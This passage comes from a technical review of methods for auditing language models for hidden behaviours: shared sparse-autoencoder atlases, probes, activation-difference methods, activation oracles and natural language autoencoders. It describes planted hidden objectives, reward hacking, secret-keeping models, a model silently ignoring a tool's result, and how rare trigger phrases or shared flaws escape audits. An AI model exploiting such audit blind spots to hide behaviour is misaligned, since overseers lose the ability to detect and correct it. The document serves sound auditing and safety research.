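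But looking up the atlas features active on one of Cedar's wrong answers wouldn't reveal what Cedar was doing when it wrote that answer, because the panel models determine which atlas features are active. To find that out, the auditor would need the unlabelled residual dictionary, and would have to find the relevant features by comparing sets of text without knowing which sets to compare.

AuditBench could supply the models for a first test, since Sheshadri and colleagues have also released smaller versions based on Qwen3 14B. Researchers could add some unaltered models and give one group of auditors a shared atlas with its residual dictionary, another an ordinary SAE catalogue, and a third only chat access. They should record which features each auditor saw and the final guesses, to distinguish missing features from ones the auditor ignored.

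## What hidden behaviour can an atlas miss?

An auditor can search an atlas and its residual dictionary, find nothing suspicious and still miss a hidden behaviour. The panel, the dictionary, the prompts and the layer can each cause this, and auditors have better remedies for some than for others.

### A flaw that the whole panel shares

The atlas treats a behaviour as normal if every panel model has it. Wu and Che list this among the limits of their method. Suppose the target and all four panel models learned from the web that a herbal remedy is safe to combine with any medicine. The atlas has an entry for this belief. On a question about the remedy, the entry's strength is 2 and the target's direction for it is (3, 0), so the atlas predicts (6, 0). If the target's real activation is (6, 1), the residual is (0, 1), which might represent a polite tone. The residual contains nothing about the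 remedy, so the residual dictionary can't capture the belief. The support strengths don't reveal it either, because they are about equal in all five models.

If no panel model had the belief, the atlas would have no entry for it. The residual would be (6, 1), with the belief as its largest component. The target is equally wrong in both cases, but the auditor is much more likely to notice the error when the panel doesn't share it.

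A shared flaw still has an entry, so an auditor could find it by reading all the entries that are active on medical questions, including those that every model supports, and comparing them with medical guidance. That takes longer, since most of these entries will be harmless. Changing the panel helps only if the new models lack the flaw, which is hard to arrange when the error is common on the web. Even a panel of models that have passed safety checks, as Wu and Che suggest, would share whatever the checks missed.

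### Ordinary error in the residual

Auditors look in the residual dictionary for what is unusual about the target, but the residual also contains errors that the atlas makes even on its own panel. The atlas left 0.53 of Qwen's variance unexplained when Qwen was on the panel and 0.73 when Qwen was held out. Holding Qwen out therefore accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.73, or a little over a quarter, and the rest would probably have been there anyway. This estimate is rough because one panel has Qwen where the other has Mistral, and the two atlases learned different features.

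Wu and Che read this gap as a measure of how much of Qwen the panel fails to cover, although part of the gap may come from computing the code without Qwen. They also call every residual feature "panel-uncovered by construction". That is true only in the sense that the atlas failed to reconstruct the feature, and the atlas failed to reconstruct more than half of Qwen's variance even with Qwen on the panel.

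The size of the gap is also a poor guide to its importance. FVU rose by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen when each was held out. But the damage to predictions grew by only 0.19 nats of cross-entropy for Mistral, compared with 0.99 for Qwen.

A residual dictionary for a panel member would help separate ordinary error from what is unusual about the target, but Wu and Che don't report one. They could train it on Qwen's residual in the atlas that includes Qwen, then rank its features on the same political transcripts. If the cluster about emergency powers ranked high there too, ordinary error would be enough to explain why the cluster appears in the target's residual.

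They report that Qwen's residual dictionary had 6,723 features in use, while Mistral's had 2,939. They take this as another sign that Qwen lies further from its panel. However, they trained Qwen's dictionary on 2 million different positions and Mistral's on 870,000 positions repeated six times. Qwen's more varied training text might be enough to keep more features in use.

Research on single-model SAEs gives a better idea of what the ordinary error contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with a linear map B from the original activation h:

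error = B h + remainder

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. This predictable part was smaller for larger dictionaries, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size however large the dictionary was, as long as the number of active features didn't change. A new SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. The remainder still raised the model's cross-entropy in proportion to its size.

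If the atlas leaves a similar remainder, some features in the residual dictionary will represent error that nobody can name. In the general audits, an average of only 32 residual features can be active at each position. Ordinary error could take up so many of these that the dictionary fails to represent a hidden behaviour with a weak effect on the activations.

Engels and colleagues also found that large and small SAEs have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens. A large residual on a passage may therefore mean that the passage is hard to reconstruct rather than that the target is unusual. An auditor can check this by calculating the panel models' residuals on the same passage.

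### Features that the dictionary lacks, combines or absorbs

Some concepts have no entry in the atlas. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

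A larger dictionary only partly solves this, because it may also combine concepts into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape, so it needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and needs only one active feature, so training for sparsity favours the combinations. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein in a GPT-2 dictionary could be broken down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

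Splitting can also hide a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. A model's habit of flattering powerful people might similarly be spread over entries for ministers, judges and executives, none of which looks important. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes, which for an atlas would mean training the whole panel dictionary several times.

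An atlas is most likely to miss rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real models, BatchTopK SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the directions, almost all of them frequent. Wu and Che's atlas also uses BatchTopK to enforce sparsity.

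The result depends heavily on the method. TopK, which allows the same number of active features at every position, recovered 43% of the directions in this test. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. The artificial directions were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text. But *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which used artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features, also reports that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test crosscoders and don't claim their figures apply to crosscoders.

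Training a dictionary on several models favours the features they share, so it may be more likely to miss a feature that only one of them uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested an earlier remedy for crosscoders, which reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features. These features must have the same direction in both models and can be active more often, which leaves more of the rest of the dictionary free to represent differences between the models.

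A hidden behaviour is likely to be rare in ordinary web text, so a dictionary trained on such text may have no feature for it. Wu and Che solved this in the planted tests by training on transcripts full of the behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is can't do that.

Even when a concept has an entry, the feature listed there may be inactive on some examples of that concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that is active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" supplies the first-letter information instead. Its direction matches the direction for S only about a fifth as well as the main feature's does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name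 the first letter, but ablating it had little effect when the researchers first removed the part of its direction that represents S.

They call this absorption, and it results from training for sparsity. The word "short" always begins with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter. The dictionary then needs one active feature instead of two and reconstructs the word no worse. An entry for phishing emails could likewise absorb the idea of deception. The general entry for deception could then be zero on a request for a phishing email, and an auditor who tracked only that entry would miss the request.

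Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They didn't test dictionaries shared by several models, but the atlas also limits how many features can be active, so it probably has the same problem. If auditors suspect something specific, they can train a probe on labelled examples instead of relying on one feature. Probes identified first letters better than the matching feature in any of the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. But auditors need to know what to look for before they can collect the examples.

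### Would a random dictionary do as well?

These faults are harder to allow for because the usual quality scores don't reveal them. To test the scores, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. The best of these partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without changing others.

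However, the version that did best could still learn a good deal, because each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. It could therefore be 0.8 times the random direction plus 0.6 times a learned, perpendicular one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variance of one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the fact-changing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

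Another test randomizes the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, label and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores for a random GPT-2, but its features did not recur when training started from a different seed. Wu and Che could therefore check whether an important feature occurs in all three versions of their atlas.

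More recent comparisons favour trained dictionaries. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which used SAE features to predict the results of clinical trials, compared these features with single neurons and random directions. A language model wrote passages to fit the name of each feature, neuron or direction. Neurons and random directions still activated on 36% to 66% of passages written for a different name, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that, in an image model, trained SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with random decoders and used fewer active features.

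Trained dictionaries thus seem to learn something real, but a high average score doesn't show that a dictionary contains the features an audit needs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks on deliberately damaged dictionaries and a perfect one. Wu and Che could add a similar control by repeating their planted tests with a partly random atlas. If the dessert brand still ranked first, the atlas's learned features would not explain the result.

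### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

In the planted tests, every answer to the audit prompts showed the objective. A model might instead misbehave only after a rare phrase, in which case the features involved may never be active during the audit. Suppose that one user request in 100,000 contains the phrase. An audit of 1,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of including it:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

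The auditor would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance. A secret password might not turn up in any number of ordinary requests.

Neither part of the atlas method makes up for this, because the target's decoder and the residual dictionary describe only the target's activations on the text used to fit them. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a related point about testing whether a model has lost information that developers tried to remove. Converting the model's responses into sparse features may reveal patterns that a scoring method would otherwise miss, but it "does not add observations".

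The best remedy is to vary the prompts as widely as possible, using different dates, languages, user identities, tools and conversation lengths. In AuditBench, inventing the user's messages revealed the model that flattered Anthropic employees, while the SAE tool's 50 fixed prompts did not.

Some behaviours may leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text, as in the tests by Kassem and colleagues. A behaviour tied to a rare phrase may leave fainter traces.

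### Other layers, attention and long answers

Wu and Che's atlases cover one layer, 60% of the way through each model, chosen because it gave good reconstructions and interpretable features in pilot tests. Other layers may be better for finding some hidden behaviours. If the model computes whom to favour in a later layer, the result doesn't exist yet at the layer the atlas covers, and if it does so much earlier, the result may have changed form by then.

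The token position an auditor examines also matters, because attention can move information from one token to another within a layer. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, the information about a word's first letter had already moved from the word to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the word had little effect on the answer. An auditor who examined only that word could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the information.

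Movement of this kind might also explain part of Wu and Che's results for Qwen. Suppressing the political direction while the model wrote its answer had a clear effect, but suppressing it only at the prompt positions had none, even at strength −64. The useful information may already have moved elsewhere, or the model may compute it again for each new token. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

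Researchers can train dictionaries at other places in the model, but these also have gaps. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3 4B's residual stream, its attention output and the output of its MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In the middle layers, the reconstructions of the MLP output explained noticeably less variance. Those of the attention output explained much of the variance but disturbed the model's predictions more. Wu and Che suggest repeating an audit at several layers, which would multiply the work of building and labelling the atlas.

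A behaviour can also be spread so thinly over an answer that it doesn't stand out at any one token. Suppose a slant adds 0.2 to a direction at each of 500 tokens, and only features stronger than 1 are active. The slant never registers as an active feature, although it adds up to 100 over the answer. A comma feature with a strength of 6 on ten tokens adds up to only 60 but is easy to see. Averaging the activations over each answer before comparing audit and control transcripts could reveal the slant, though not what it means. This would work only if the control transcripts lacked the slant.

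### A familiar feature with a new use

A model could also use an ordinary feature to do something unusual. Suppose the panel models and the target all represent a request for a phishing email with the same feature, which has direction (1, 0) and strength 3, so the activation is (3, 0) in every model. Later layers in the panel models then raise the score for a refusal, but someone has trained the target's later layers to raise the score for a helpful answer. The atlas misses this change because it still reconstructs the target's activation perfectly, so the residual is zero and the support strength looks normal.

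This is plausible because Ognev and colleagues found in their tests that features that respond to the same text in different models don't always have the same effects.

A target may also use a familiar feature more often than the panel does. OpenAI could see such an increase in GPT-4o's toxic persona feature because it applied the SAE directly to the retrained model. In Wu and Che's atlas, the feature's strength comes from the panel, so it wouldn't rise if the target used the feature more. The fitted direction would be longer if the target used the feature more on all text, but if the increase occurred only on certain questions, the extra activity would be left in the residual without the feature's label.

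The best check is to intervene on the same entry in both the target and a panel model and compare their answers. If amplifying the phishing entry makes Llama refuse and the target comply, the auditor has found the new use. Each entry needs a separate experiment, so this is practical only for entries that already seem important.

All of these problems occur in models that nobody has trained to evade this kind of audit. Training a model against the audit's readings may make it harder to read.

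### How much does an empty result tell an auditor?

An auditor can estimate the value of an empty result with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let d be the chance that the audit finds such a behaviour if it exists, and f the chance of a false alarm in a model without one. Then

P(hidden behaviour, given that the audit found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

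Nobody has measured these rates for an atlas, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose that p is 10% and that the prompts have a 50% chance of triggering the behaviour. If they do, there is a 70% chance that a feature represents it at the chosen layer. If there is such a feature, the auditor has a 60% chance of recognising it, given that its label may be wrong or missing. Then d is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the result is

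0.1 × 0.79 / (0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.089

The empty result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to about 9%. The probability would fall to about 5% if d were 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and to about 1% if d were 90%.

False alarms also make an empty result less informative. If the audit raised them in 21% of harmless models, an empty result would leave the probability of a hidden behaviour at 10%, because the auditor would be just as likely to find nothing in a harmless model as in one with a hidden behaviour.

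Repeating the search on the same transcripts has a limited benefit. If the prompts have only a 50% chance of triggering the behaviour, even a perfect dictionary and an auditor who never makes a mistake can't lower the probability that the behaviour is present below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. A second set of prompts with its own 50% chance would lower this to 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%, but only if it differs from the first in ways that affect whether the behaviour appears. If a secret password is the only trigger and neither set contains it, both audits will miss the behaviour.

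## How do atlases compare with other ways of auditing a model?

Some other tools avoid particular weaknesses of an atlas. For example, a tool that reads the target's own activations can detect when the target uses a familiar feature more often than the panel does. The tools also differ in what an auditor must know beforehand, what access they need and how much work each new model takes. Researchers have tested them on different models and tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't establish which is better.

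### Linear probes

A linear probe suits an auditor who already knows what to look for. The auditor collects texts with and without a property, such as harmful intent, and runs the model on them. Training then finds a direction w and a constant b for which

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 when the activation h comes from a text with the property, and close to 0 otherwise. With w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (3, 1) gives w·h + b = 1.5 and p = 0.82, while (1, 2) gives −1.5 and 0.18. For a new model, the auditor only has to run the same texts again and fit a new direction.

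*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared SAE features with ordinary probes for detecting harmful intent. On kinds of prompts absent from the training data, ordinary probes were still almost perfect, and single SAE features did much worse. A probe restricted to about 20 SAE features and a probe that used the SAE's whole reconstruction both did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The result for the reconstruction suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

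In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on SAE features in conditions that might favour them, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Across 113 data sets, these probes sometimes beat ordinary methods, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods didn't consistently improve the results.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state their position in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe can score only a property for which someone has examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can list features that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's toxic persona feature and the copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS-20B support this argument, because the researchers had no labelled examples of either when they began.

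*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable test, in which an auditing agent used an SAE to look for the root cause of a model's planted misbehaviour. Although this is a discovery task, the SAE didn't reliably raise the agent's success rate. The agent's reports cited features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers had trained the SAE on general text, without the documents that had taught the model this idea. An atlas trained on web text could fail for the same reason.

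### Subtracting the model before fine-tuning

If the auditor has the model from before its latest training, comparing activations directly may be enough. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning and compute the average difference at each of the first five token positions:

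δ_j = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

Suppose the original model's activation is (4, 0) on a chess text and (0, 3) on a French one, and the fine-tuned model's activations are (4, 1) and (0, 4). Subtracting the original activation from the fine-tuned one gives (0, 1) both times. The content of the texts cancels out, leaving what the fine-tuning added to both.

The researchers interpret the difference with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, then records which word the model predicts next. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers ordinary requests. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words like "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a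 barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which also sent up to five prompts to both models. Across 33 test models, the agent identified at least the broad objective in 91% of cases and earned one of the top two grades, which require specific details, in 30%. The best agent without the lens used up to 50 prompts, identified at least the broad objective in 39% of cases, and earned one of the top two grades in 1%. With the lens results but no prompts, the first agent still identified the broad objective in 82% of cases.

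The method requires an earlier version of the model, so an auditor can't use it if the target's origin is unknown or its developer has published no earlier version. The earlier version doesn't have to be the last one before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues repeated the test for five sets of false facts in two models, subtracting the pretrained base model instead of the chat model, and found no significant difference in the agent's grades. An auditor could therefore use a public base model when the developer hasn't released later versions.

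These results are probably due largely to the narrow fine-tuning. Each test model was fine-tuned on examples about one subject, so it could improve by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference, the models predicted their fine-tuning text less well, and two of the three models examined predicted ordinary text better. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces. When there were as many web documents as fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. General chat training left few traces or none. Developers normally train on much more varied data, so the 91% doesn't carry over to a commercial release.

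The objectives Wu and Che planted may have left similar traces, because each came from its own small LoRA. They had the unaltered Mistral and Qwen, so they could easily have tested the Activation Difference Lens on the same six models. They didn't, so the atlas has been shown to beat only an SAE and a crosscoder at this task, and a simpler method might have done as well.

### Asking a model about activations

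Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target to answer questions about activations taken from the target. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

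h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a target activation of (0, 2) is scaled to (0, 5). Adding this to h gives (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept single activations, whole sequences or differences between two models.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. It answers questions about hidden instructions and yes-or-no questions about texts, and it predicts the words just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues train it only on activations from the original model, then use it on fine-tuned versions without further training. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

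When tested on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues with prompts that asked for the secret directly, the oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%, both well below what prefilling the model's answer had achieved. The oracle also interpreted activation differences about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, and needed no tuning for each model. In that test, half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and both methods averaged only 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the training.

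Oracles often give wrong answers, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may give a plausible reply without finding anything about Russia in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When they asked one of these oracles why a model had given an answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation involving memorable brand names.

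### Describing activations without a question

A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. They train both to reduce the average error:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

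*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* points out that a natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English in place of an SAE's dictionary, so it has no entries to label.

Before this training, both copies learn from another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some early NLAs began producing garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. NLAs trained with this step explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced this figure, so the NLAs probably don't rely on a private code.

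But accurate reconstruction doesn't require every statement in the text to be true. Suppose the activation for a chess puzzle in French is (3, 1). The reconstructor maps "a chess puzzle" to (3, 0), with a squared error of 1, and "a chess puzzle in French" to (3, 1), with an error of 0. If it also maps "a chess puzzle from a French newspaper" to (3, 1), the error is still 0, so the verbaliser isn't penalised for inventing the newspaper.

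Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such invented claims. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims.

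*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* tested this weakness. The true description of an activation got a better reconstruction score than a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. But when compared with a fluent description of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, the true one scored better only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, although *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* identifies it as the main criterion users of these tools apply.

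Training on truthfulness helps somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became more accurate but less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

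### What NLAs have found in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs on its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and before the prompt's only plausible cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

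They also repeated Anthropic's version of the reward-hacking game with a new agent. The target was a Claude model trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The target had then learned to exploit those biases. With an NLA, the agent could trace the behaviour to the model's knowledge of the biases even without access to the training data. The SAE failed to help in this test.

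The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some information about the invented study. An auditor can do the same only with access to the target's weights, not just its activations. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but didn't mention reward models. When the agent could search only the pretraining text that contained the invented study, it did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

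NLAs don't reliably explain why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3 8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. A judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the model's mistake. Longer training and better NLA designs didn't improve the results. Bazzani and Mossing also cite the August 2026 study *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

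A stronger model reading the text may also reduce the need for an NLA. Qwen3 8B judged a writer's age, native language or historical period more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when it read only the text. Tests of internal tools should therefore include a capable model that reads the same transcript.

Another obstacle is that describing every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. The ordinary NLA in Bazzani and Mossing's study generated about a million descriptions during its main training. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions, but it weakens any signal that appears at only one token. In their tests, a secret word became harder to find as the stretch grew, whereas signs that the model had made up a fact became easier to find until the stretch was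 longer than the made-up passage.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announces a public site, built with Neuronpedia, where people can try NLAs on several open models. An auditor would normally have to train an NLA for a model that has no published one.

### Behavioural auditing by agents

An agent that only chats with the target model doesn't need its activations or an earlier version of it, so it can audit a commercial model whose weights are secret. Such agents have found most of the planted behaviours in some tests, and the most successful tools in AuditBench only varied the text given to the model. Karvonen and colleagues had considered using an oracle to detect invented facts, but found that simple prompting worked well.

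Chatting with a model works less well when its answers don't reveal the behaviour, as the 39% for GPT-5 without the Activation Difference Lens suggests. That figure is an average, and results varied widely between models. The agent did very well on the models trained to play a word-guessing game, because their answers readily disclosed the game.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, behavioural tests found a problem and internal tools helped explain it. Automated conversations showed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The researchers then traced the influence of individual SAE features on the output and found one for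 "ends with 91" that was active before the tool ran, which supported this explanation. An atlas entry couldn't have provided that evidence, because an entry's strength comes from the panel.

### Choosing a tool

The table compares these tools and crosscoders by what they require and the most relevant result so far.

| Tool | What the auditor needs beforehand | Access | Work for a new model | Result so far |
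|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A known property and labelled examples | Activations | One run over the examples and a quick fit | Detects known properties better than SAE features do |
| Activation Difference Lens | An earlier version of the model | Activations of both versions, and steering | Running both on 10,000 texts and tuning the steering | Broad objective found in 91% of narrowly trained test models |
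| Activation Oracle | A question | Activations, and weights to train the oracle | 10 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters; none for fine-tuned versions | Secret word found in 21% of cases, against 4% for earlier internal tools |
| NLA | A choice of which tokens to describe | Activations, and weights to train the NLA | Training two copies of the model | Root cause of a planted objective found without training data |
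| Behavioural agent | Nothing, though a suspicion helps | Chat | Running the agent | Most successful kind of tool in AuditBench |
| Crosscoder | A second model | Activations of both models | A new crosscoder for each pair | Political and copyright features in real models |
| Shared atlas | A suspicion, or two sets of text to compare | Activations of the target and the panel | A linear fit and a residual dictionary | Planted objectives ranked first, on prompts that brought them out |

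An atlas is rarely the obvious first choice for auditing one model. A behavioural agent is easier to run, a probe is better for a known property, and subtracting an earlier version of the model makes fewer assumptions about what the models share. An atlas becomes more useful when an auditor compares many models on one set of features. Comparing ten models in pairs would take 45 crosscoders. Wu and Che used 400 million training tokens for each crosscoder, so 45 would take 18 billion at that rate. If an atlas were built on four of the ten models, the other six would each need only an attachment.

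The other tools don't allow the same kind of comparison between models. Subtracting Qwen's activations from Llama's is meaningless, because the numbers in their residual streams don't correspond. Probes can be compared across models, but only for properties that someone chose in advance. Two NLAs may describe the same state in different words, and neither has numbered entries to look up. Kim and colleagues report that an NLA trained for one model can describe activations from other models connected to their Universal Activation Bus. That would avoid training a separate NLA for each model, but an auditor would still have to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

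So far, the evidence for this advantage comes more from the design of atlases than from audit results. Wu and Che found that Qwen's support profile stood out even when Qwen was on the panel. The attached models' profiles had similarities of 0.66 to 0.79 with Qwen's and 0.74 to 0.89 with those of the other three panel members. Each score summarises 65,536 features, so an auditor can't tell from it which behaviour to investigate. Wu and Che's findings about planted objectives and political framing came from the residual dictionaries, which have no shared numbering.

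A shared atlas would be most useful to an organisation that reviews many models, such as a company choosing among open models or a public body that tests new releases. Suppose its auditors find that a feature for nationality affects how one model judges loan applications. They could check the same atlas entry for nine other models and start by testing the ones that support it strongly. If they corrected a misleading label, the correction would apply to all ten models. To compare how active the feature is in each model, they would need a design with separate encoders, such as SharedSAE.

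## How should a finding be checked and reported, and who can do it?

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model refuses questions about loans more often when the writer is an immigrant. Wu and Che describe how an auditor could use an atlas to investigate such gaps. They also suggest training a model to refuse one group more often and checking whether the audit finds the relevant features, but they haven't run this test.

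The auditor should establish that the gap exists before looking inside the model. They write 500 loan questions in two versions, one opening with "I moved here ten years ago" and the other with "I was born here". The model refuses 90 of the immigrant versions (18%) and 40 of the native-born versions (8%). It refuses both versions in 30 pairs, only the immigrant version in 60, and only the native-born version in 10. If the opening made no difference, the 70 pairs with different outcomes would tend to split evenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 10 would occur by chance less than one time in a billion, provided that the 500 questions are distinct and not repeated samples of a few questions.

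Even so, the model may be reacting to something other than immigration. "Ten years ago" could suggest a short credit history, so the auditor should try other openings. They should also give the panel models the same questions to find out whether the gap is unusual.

An auditor who only wants to report the gap can stop here. Explaining its cause requires further checks, each of which supports a limited conclusion.

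| Check | Claim it supports | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | The model refuses immigrants' loan questions more often | The gap disappears with other wordings |
| Candidate features | A feature's activity goes with the gap | The link disappears on new questions |
| Label on unseen text | The feature represents what its label describes | It is also active on unrelated text |
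| Support in the target | The target has a direction for the feature | The support disappears when the auditor attaches the target with other text |
| Steering and ablation at several strengths | Changing the direction changes the gap | The effect is erratic, or both groups' refusals change equally |
| Unrelated prompts | The intervention leaves other abilities intact | Other answers get worse |
| Random directions | The effect depends on this direction | Random directions of the same size do as much |
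| Another seed or panel | The finding doesn't depend on one dictionary | No similar feature turns up |

### Choosing candidate features

If candidates were chosen by how much each feature's strength differs between the two versions, features for migration would rank at the top simply because only one version mentions migration. This would happen even for a model that treats both groups alike.

The ranking should therefore take the refusals into account. For each feature, the auditor can calculate how much its strength changes between the two versions, then compare the changes in the 60 pairs where the model refused only the immigrant with those in the other 440. A feature for the word "moved" changes by about the same amount in every pair, so it ranks lower. A feature for doubts about someone's legal status might change more in the 60 pairs. The auditor should measure features only on the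 tokens of the questions, because features that respond to the wording of a refusal would otherwise rank first.

### How many features pass by chance?

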